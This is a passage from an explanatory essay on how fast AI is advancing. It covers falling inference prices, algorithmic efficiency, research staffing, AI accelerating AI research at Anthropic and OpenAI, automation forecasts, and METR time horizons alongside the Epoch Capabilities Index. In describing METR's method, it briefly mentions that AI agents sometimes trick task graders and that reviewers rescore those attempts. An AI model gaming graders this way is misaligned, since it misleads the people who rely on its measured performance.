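price ≈ 2 × parameters in use × tokens × cost per FLOP × markup

A model does about two FLOP per parameter for each token, so making it smaller or having it reason in fewer tokens lowers the cost of running it proportionally. Better chips lower the cost per FLOP, and competition lowers the markup.

*The Price of Progress* (2025), another paper led by Gundlach, tried to separate these causes. To remove the effect of competition, it looked at open models. Any company can download these and sell access to them, so sellers can't charge much more than their costs. It then divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining gain, which it attributed to algorithms, was about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* presents this figure, Ho's 2.8 and Amodei's 4 as three estimates that closely agree. The agreement is partly luck,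 because the threefold estimate is for running models and Ho's is for training them.

If algorithms cut the price threefold a year and a dollar buys about 1.35 times more computing each year, the two together cut it about fourfold. That leaves a factor of about three in the 13-fold drop unexplained. Competition is a likely cause, since the first company to offer a new ability can charge extra until rivals match it. Two years on, when most of that premium should have gone, the price falls 4.7-fold a year, close to the fourfold that algorithms and chips can explain. But the studies cover different benchmarks and years, so this division is rough. A reader's comment under the article adds that investors have been covering large losses at AI companies, and that some of the price cuts may be subsidies.

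The effect of smaller models can't be separated from the effect of better algorithms, because a small model matches an older, larger one only if its developer trained it better. The effect is large. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

None of this measures how fast the frontier moves. A company that makes an existing ability cheaper knows the ability is possible and can often train on the answers of a model that has it. Developing a new ability, with no such model to copy, may take a larger training run, new data and several failed attempts. In principle, the price of every existing score could fall 13-fold a year while no model reached a higher one. Lower prices do help at the frontier indirectly, since developers can then afford longer reasoning,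 more attempts at practice tasks and more experiments. But the factor of 13 doesn't belong in the calculation of effective compute. Using it in place of the factor of 3 would give growth of 52-fold a year, which nobody has observed.

### Researchers and experiments

New algorithms require both people who have ideas and computers to test them. For example, the researchers who proposed the older rule in 2020 were working with small models, where it gives similar results to Chinchilla's ratio. Gundlach and colleagues expect this to happen often with improvements that depend on scale. A method that looks useless in a small test might be excellent in a large one, but a laboratory can't discover this if it can't afford the large test.

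Progress also tends to need more and more research effort. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), compared growth rates in several industries with the number of researchers behind them. In its best-known case, Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate fell by about 7% a year. The paper also found declines in research productivity in farming and medicine, and estimated that it halves about every 13 years in the American economy as a whole.

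For chips, each doubling raised the number of researchers needed for the next by about 14%. Algorithmic efficiency that triples every year doubles 1.6 times a year. If ideas in AI get harder to find at the same rate per doubling, laboratories need about 24% more researchers every year to keep up that pace.

They have been hiring much faster than that. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put its revenue at about $6.5 million per employee, so if revenue was then running at $25 billion a year, the company had nearly 4,000 people. Its headcount had therefore multiplied by about 1.9 each year. Many of the new employees work in sales or operations, and research staff may have grown more slowly. Even so, hiring can't grow this fast indefinitely. Another five years of doubling would take OpenAI alone past 120,000 people, and it would be competing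 with other companies for people with skills that take years to learn. 80,000 Hours concludes that neither computing power nor the research workforce can keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030.

A simple model shows what a slowdown would do. Davidson describes a ratio that many models of AI research use, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of the inputs to research. Suppose that this ratio stays constant, that staff and compute count equally as inputs, and that today's threefold gain needs all of the present growth in both:

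ln(efficiency gain) = k × (ln(staff growth) + ln(compute growth)) / 2

With staff doubling and compute quadrupling each year, k is 1.06. The table uses that value to calculate slower cases, in which compute grows 56% a year and staff grows 20%.

| Case | Staff | Compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute | Time to grow twelvefold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth | 2 times | 4 times | 3 times | 12 times | 1 year |
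| Hiring slows | 1.2 times | 4 times | 2.3 times | 9.2 times | 1.1 years |
| Compute slows | 2 times | 1.56 times | 1.8 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 years |
| Both slow | 1.2 times | 1.56 times | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 3.2 years |

When both slow, progress that now takes a year takes a little over three. Compute accounts for most of the slowdown, because there is less of it both for training and for the experiments that improve training. Progress would slow gradually, since researchers would still have recent ideas to work through.

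The table's assumptions could be too pessimistic or too optimistic. If new ideas in AI are getting harder to find only as fast as they did for chips, laboratories have been hiring more people than they need to sustain the pace of progress, and slower hiring would hardly affect it. If most efficiency gains depend on scale, slower growth in compute would reduce progress more than the table shows. AI that takes over researchers' work could keep a shortage of staff from limiting progress, but testing ideas would still require chips.

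## AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies can't keep doubling their research staff every year, but they can run more copies of a model that does research. If those copies produce a better model, that model can do the next round of research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides the work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. How much of this work AI can take over largely determines whether progress accelerates, stays exponential, or slows once the one-off gains in chips and staff run out.

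### The feedback equation

Let A be the level of a company's software, measured by how much the company gets out of each chip, and let R be the research effort that goes into improving it. A common economic model of research is:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, but λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as the software gets better.

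When people do the research, research effort R grows only as fast as companies hire. For the software level A to grow steadily, A^β has to rise as fast as R^λ, so A grows λ/β times as fast as R. In the long run, the software therefore doubles λ/β times for each doubling of research effort.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. With A in place of R, the equation becomes:

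growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement brings the next one sooner and growth accelerates. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth slows, even if the laboratory is fully automated.

The table takes λ as 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| λ/β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
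|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 49 years | 9,000 years |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | 3.6 years | 12 years |
| 1 | The same | 2.5 years | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2 years | 3.1 years |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | 1.2 years | 1.3 years |

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought put the ratio at 1.2, with a low estimate of 0.4 and a high estimate of 3.6. Earlier that year, Daniel Eth and Davidson argued that the ratio could well exceed 1, in which case AI progress might accelerate without new chips. Researchers at Epoch AI found a ratio of about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program with unusually complete development records.

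These estimates fall on both sides of 1, so it's unclear whether growth would accelerate. A ratio slightly above 1 wouldn't cause an overnight explosion. At 1.2, a 32-fold gain takes two years, compared with two and a half at a ratio of 1. The ratio also can't stay above 1 forever, since software efficiency must have some limit.

Even with a ratio below 1, full automation could speed up progress a great deal without an explosion, as long as factories keep adding chips. R is then proportional to the computing power available to AI researchers multiplied by A, and the growth rate of A settles at r / (1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. With r at 0.8 and computing power growing 56% a year, efficiency would grow almost sixfold a year (1.56^4). At the same ratio, human researchers whose numbers grew 20% a year would improve efficiency by only 16% a year (1.2^0.8). At a ratio of 0.4,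 automated research would improve efficiency by about a third each year.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Nobody has automated all of AI research. The best evidence of how much AI already speeds it up comes from METR, which had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free tokens from Anthropic but no payment. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), did not ask to try the models.

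METR compared the rate of improvement since October 2025 with the earlier rate on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
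| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

At 1.9 times the old rate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. The newer, unreleased models make a lasting change of pace look more likely than a single jump.

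METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The main analysis may understate how good Anthropic's older models were, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. The team wasn't unanimous in its overall judgement, which also draws on evidence that METR couldn't publish.

METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought that other factors probably contributed a lot in late 2025. One of Anthropic's researchers said hiring was probably the biggest factor. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that the staff disagreed about AI's contribution.

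On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the true acceleration were 1.4, the same share would give only 1.31. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI risk, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for this year. A result of 1.74 would therefore be a large surprise, while 1.31 would be close to what a well-informed outsider had expected.

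Outsiders can't work out which, because Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

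Anthropic's private figures at least agree with METR's. In its public August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators. It would be surprising if Anthropic were exaggerating the number in private while playing it down in public. Still, the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence that AI caused it, because the public can see the benchmark analysis but almost none of the reasoning behind the 80%.

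### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

On November 18, OpenAI published a different kind of measurement, an estimate of how often AI agents complete without help the tasks its researchers give them. The success rates below come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
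| Work that would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, they succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If researchers learned to keep unsuitable tasks for themselves, the success rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

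At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, and one in ten used at least $23,000 worth. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the average researcher's agents ran for a combined 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, an elevenfold increase. Running time doesn't measure results, though, and in interviews researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, helped to find key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

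OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The announcement, *Research acceleration* (2026), warned that overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with the growth in code and experiments.

### Ten times faster, or less than twice?

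Doubling the pace of AI progress requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

If effective compute normally grows twelvefold a year, doubling the pace of progress makes it grow 144-fold, which is two years' growth in one. Chips still supply a factor of four, so algorithms have to supply a factor of 36 instead of three. That requires algorithmic efficiency to grow 3.3 times as fast (ln 36 / ln 3). Cotra uses a range of two to three times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

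Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute count equally, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as effective to double or triple output. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner. She means that each researcher would do ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

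Other evidence gives very different answers.

| Evidence | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trial, February 2026 | Software developers outside the AI companies | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| OpenAI's survey, November 2026 | Staff that researchers would trade for agents | About 1.7 times |
| Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, August 2026 | Coding at AI companies | 2 times |
| Anthropic's survey, April 2026 | Coding by its own staff | 4 times |
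| Cotra's calculation, November 2026 | Research labour at Anthropic | About 10 times |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | Staff's own work | About 12 times |

METR thinks the trial understated the speed-up, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part and risk working without it. The trial also tested older models. But METR gave little weight to Anthropic's polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and it had already criticised Anthropic's earlier survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. People may also feel that AI makes them much faster when it hasn't increased their output much.

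The OpenAI figure comes from a hypothetical question, to which the median researcher answered that they would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the agents. If the remaining 60% with agents do as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's work by 1 / 0.6, or 1.67. Researchers may have been reluctant to give up colleagues, even in a survey, but someone whose agents made the whole team ten times faster should have accepted a much larger cut. Anthropic's models may help far more than OpenAI's, but it seems more likely that a tenfold speed-up is too high. That would mean METR's estimate is too high, AI caused less than 80% of the acceleration, or research depends more on labour than Cotra assumes.

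### How the AI Futures Project arrived at 2027

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has made the most detailed forecasts of this feedback. Its model has four steps.

1. Estimate how much effective compute it would take to reach an "Automated Coder", AI so good at programming that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for code.
2. Simulate the growth of effective compute from chips and software research. As AI takes over more coding, research gets faster, and effective compute grows faster in turn.
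3. Track AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run, until it reaches a "Superhuman AI Researcher". A company would rather have this AI alone than a team of the world's best researchers without AI.
4. Repeat the simulation many times with different assumptions to get a range of dates.

The estimate in step 1 used to rest on METR's measurements of task length. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a method based on how much AI speeds up coding. A simplified version assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated in August that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, the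 doublings take about 21 months, which gives May 2028.

Estimates of how much AI helps today differ enough to move the forecast by about a year and a half. If AI had already made coding ten times as fast in November, the excess would need only 1.1 more doublings, and an Automated Coder would arrive around April 2027. With a starting speed-up of 1.7, it would take two years.

In August the three forecasters gave median dates for an Automated Coder of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). METR then published its assessment, which Lifland and colleagues took to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

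| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Simple extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in AI's speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

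All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. The research taste method gives that date even if progress doesn't speed up, so the forecast doesn't depend entirely on an intelligence explosion. The forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass the top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The methods agree partly because they share evidence. Most use data from Anthropic, and METR's report was the largest single influence on the forecasters. The full model's date also comes only from the simulations that match reality, which are fewer than 4% of its runs. With so few matches, the model's structure may be wrong, and selecting the runs that match doesn't fix that. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. METR's result is a good reason to expect automated research sooner than they did in August, but not to be confident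 about the year.

The forecasts also assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. In August the group said its dates apply if companies go as fast as is technically feasible. This condition could easily fail, since Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause. Anyone who expects a deliberate slowdown should therefore expect later dates.

### Experiments need chips

AI can supply unlimited suggestions, but a company still has to test them. As Brinsa points out, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up can still wait for a training run. In the feedback equation, suppose that labour and experimental compute count equally and that the compute is fixed. Research effort then rises only with the square root of A:

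growth rate of A = c × A^(λ/2 − β)

Each doubling of research effort now requires four times as much AI labour, so growth accelerates only if λ/β is greater than 2, well above Davidson and Houlden's central estimate. If compute and labour can't replace each other at all, extra labour eventually adds nothing. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to test whether labour can replace compute. They found that it largely could in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments.

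The best reply is that better software also reduces the compute experiments need. If a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. If every experiment needed proportionally less compute as A rose, the threshold for λ/β would go back to 1. With better research taste, the company would also avoid some experiments that lead nowhere. A shortage of labour was also holding some research back. One of Anthropic's researchers told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

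Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is some evidence that acceleration can continue, although Anthropic redacted the analysis. It is weaker evidence over longer periods, because some improvements show their value only at large scale, and frontier experiments get bigger as the frontier advances. OpenAI's researchers also seem to find compute harder to replace than people, since they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents, but only 30% of its compute.

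### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Even if AI does most of the work instantly, the rest takes as long as before. If AI does a share s of the work and people do the remainder at their old speed, the greatest possible speed-up is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

| Share of work that AI does | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

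The first row is Anthropic's estimate for August. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, where "led" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude itself supplied some of the ratings behind this figure. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

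People who expect acceleration can answer that the 26% excludes work that AI speeds up but does not lead. The share is also rising quickly; it was under 1% in February. The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks, but a laboratory can change how it works. For example, if agents are bad at choosing the best of ten ideas but can easily test all ten, the laboratory needs less human judgement.

This answer holds as long as testing is cheap, but a company can't afford to do ten frontier training runs to find out which choices work best. The formula also makes the timing hard to predict. If AI goes from doing 90% of the work to 99%, the limit rises from 10 to 100, the same tenfold increase as going from nothing to 90%. Progress could therefore look gradual for a long time and then accelerate sharply, or stall because of a few tasks that AI still can't do.

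### Tasks with clear answers

METR's central estimate covers well-specified tasks, which developers can most easily train models to do, so scores on the index could rise faster than AI's ability to do open-ended research. OpenAI's data fit this concern, since its agents often succeed at monitoring training runs for problems, but researchers complain about their judgement. METR listed overfitting to benchmarks and an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

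However, AI research contains an unusually large amount of well-specified work. A researcher can check whether a change lowers the loss or makes a program run faster. AI that was excellent at these tasks and mediocre at running a business could still speed up the development of its successor.

Research judgement may be easier to automate than it seems. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But that task is well specified, because the benchmarks are already known. Deciding what is worth measuring is harder, and a laboratory that chooses the wrong measure won't get better AI by optimising it faster.

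Chan and colleagues recommend that companies run controlled comparisons of researchers with and without AI, and track how researchers spend their time and how the company divides its compute. The comparisons would show AI's effect most clearly, but they are getting harder to run because the people who benefit most from AI are the least willing to work without it.

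## Measuring how fast capability grows

The two measures used most in arguments about how fast AI is improving are the length of task a model can complete, which METR calls its time horizon, and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both cover much the same models over the same years, but on the usual charts the time horizon curves sharply upwards while the index rises in a nearly straight line. Whether capability is growing exponentially therefore depends partly on the choice of scale.

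### How METR measures a time horizon

METR chose task length because of how AI agents fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observes that agents often struggle to string many steps together even when they have the skills for each step. The measurement works like this:

1. METR collects tasks with clear instructions and a program that grades the result. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
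2. Skilled professionals do each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
3. A model, running as an agent, attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for attempts that tricked the grader and rescore them.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time people needed.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

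Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve as:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a person needs to do the task. The constant a represents the model's ability, and b determines how much its odds of success drop each time the task doubles in length. At 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b). At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(1.39/b).

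*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that in August 2025 METR measured GPT-5's time horizons at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. Those two points give b = 0.565 and are enough to draw the whole curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 99% |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
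| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

The curve is so flat that the time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Someone who can check the work and discard failures may care about the two-hour figure, while someone who has to rely on the result needs a figure nearer the top of the table. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks would distort it. If b stays the same from one model to the next, the 80% horizon follows the 50% horizon with a delay. GPT-5's two figures differ by a factor of 5.5, which is about 2.5 doublings, or a delay of ten and a half months at one doubling every 131 days.

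A 50% success rate can reflect differences between tasks more than chance on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning the model on a task it failed will therefore often produce another failure.

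The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works on them. A model usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would. Combining short tasks also doesn't make a longer one. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

### Seven months, then about four

METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the 50% horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models.

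| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks | Yearly growth, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The revised figure for 2019 onwards still uses the old measurements of the earliest models. Growth has clearly been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. But revising the tasks, without adding any new models, shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. The measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR concluded that the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

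Errors in the human timings matter less for the pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with the uncertainty in those timings included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would shift every model's horizon by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged. The pace could be wrong if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are, which would hide some of the growth. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

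METR published another update on November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found some abilities still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's report that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year.

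A week is much longer than one well-informed forecaster expected. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March she thought this forecast was much too conservative.

### Running out of long tasks

The same progress has made the horizon harder to measure. METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time, but the best models now succeed at nearly everything in the older set. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set.

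The result for Claude Opus 4.6, released early in the year, shows how wide the uncertainty had become. Its horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, a difference of almost 16 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A measurement this imprecise can't be used to tell whether a new model is ahead of the trend or behind it.

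Longer tasks take much more work to add. METR usually has about four people attempt each task, so timing a week-long task takes 160 hours of skilled work, and timing a month-long one takes around 640. If horizons double every four months, so does the work needed to time each new task at the frontier. People also fail more often at long tasks. METR averages only the successful attempts, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

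The relationship between task length and difficulty may also change for longer tasks. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for the models and compared that with how long it took people. Longer tasks were generally harder, but between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but they point out that difficulty could level off or rise steeply again beyond 30 hours, roughly where the existing tasks end.

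### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the problem of running out of tasks by joining many benchmarks together. When models get close to full marks on an old benchmark, a harder one takes over. In August 2026 the index drew on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, though most models had taken only a minority of the tests. It uses this equation, which Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains:

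score = σ(s × (C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope s measures how sharply the benchmark separates models of similar ability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0 and 100%, along an S-shaped curve. If the slope is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and a model that scores 27% is one unit below, so their capabilities differ by three units. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best fit all the scores at once.

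The units are arbitrary, like those of IQ. Epoch AI set GPT-5 at 150, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores about 130. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is equivalent to the gap between those two models roughly every 17 months. Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher than GPT-5 did 15 months earlier, a rate of 19 points a year, which is faster than the trend. Two models are too few to establish a new rate, but they show no sign of a slowdown.

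### Did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for acceleration using four measures: Epoch AI's own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a fixed date, and checked how well each predicted the following six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process. This guards against the common mistake of trusting a flexible curve that fits past results perfectly but predicts badly.

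On the first three measures, a single straight line fit the data worse than curves that speed up. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means faster than exponential growth, because a straight line on a logarithmic scale is already exponential. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the test shows that progress sped up but not how fast it is now.

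WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes acceleration hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Developers and testers concentrate on these subjects because answers are easy to check, and averaging more benchmarks of this kind can't correct for this focus. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much, or at all, on work that is hard to check.

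### Tidy tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes people sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, while most jobs involve other people, unstated preferences and results that no program can grade. METR's follow-up work found that agents did much worse when people judged the whole result than when an automatic test graded the work.

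The people METR times are also new to each task. Someone who knows a project well can be much faster. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the hired testers on tasks taken from METR's code. At that ratio, a 40-hour horizon corresponds to about four hours of work by an experienced employee.

METR has been criticized for testing mostly software tasks. It responds that it found similar exponential trends in other fields, starting from different levels, and that it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. That response depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for AI, which isn't always true. A time horizon doesn't mean much where this link is weak. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that the link was weak for understanding video, and work by Mertens and others that found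 it weak across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

Naam (2026) makes the harshest comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which checks these charts against records of how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used capability index scores to estimate METR-style time horizons for recent models. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for a comparable model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's agents succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

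Part of this gap comes from applying the conversion to tasks longer than METR could measure well. Another part may come from requests that nobody could have completed. If 15% of the requests that staff give to agents are impossible or hopelessly vague, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to score 80% overall. METR removes such tasks from its set.

The success rates OpenAI published for its agents provide a check on how fast capability is growing, as well as on its level. Fitting METR's curve to the March and October figures gives rough time horizons for real work.

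| Horizon for OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | About 50 minutes | About 2.2 hours |
| 80% success | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled in about five months, fairly close to METR's pace, and 2.2 hours is of the same order as the four hours of an experienced employee's time. The 80% horizon hardly changed. These figures are based on only two data points per month, and the 80% values are well outside the range of the data, though Naam's 12 minutes is close to them. If they are roughly right, agents are quickly learning to do longer jobs some of the time but are becoming reliable only slowly. METR says its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so this difference would not appear on its chart.

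### Is the exponential in the ruler?

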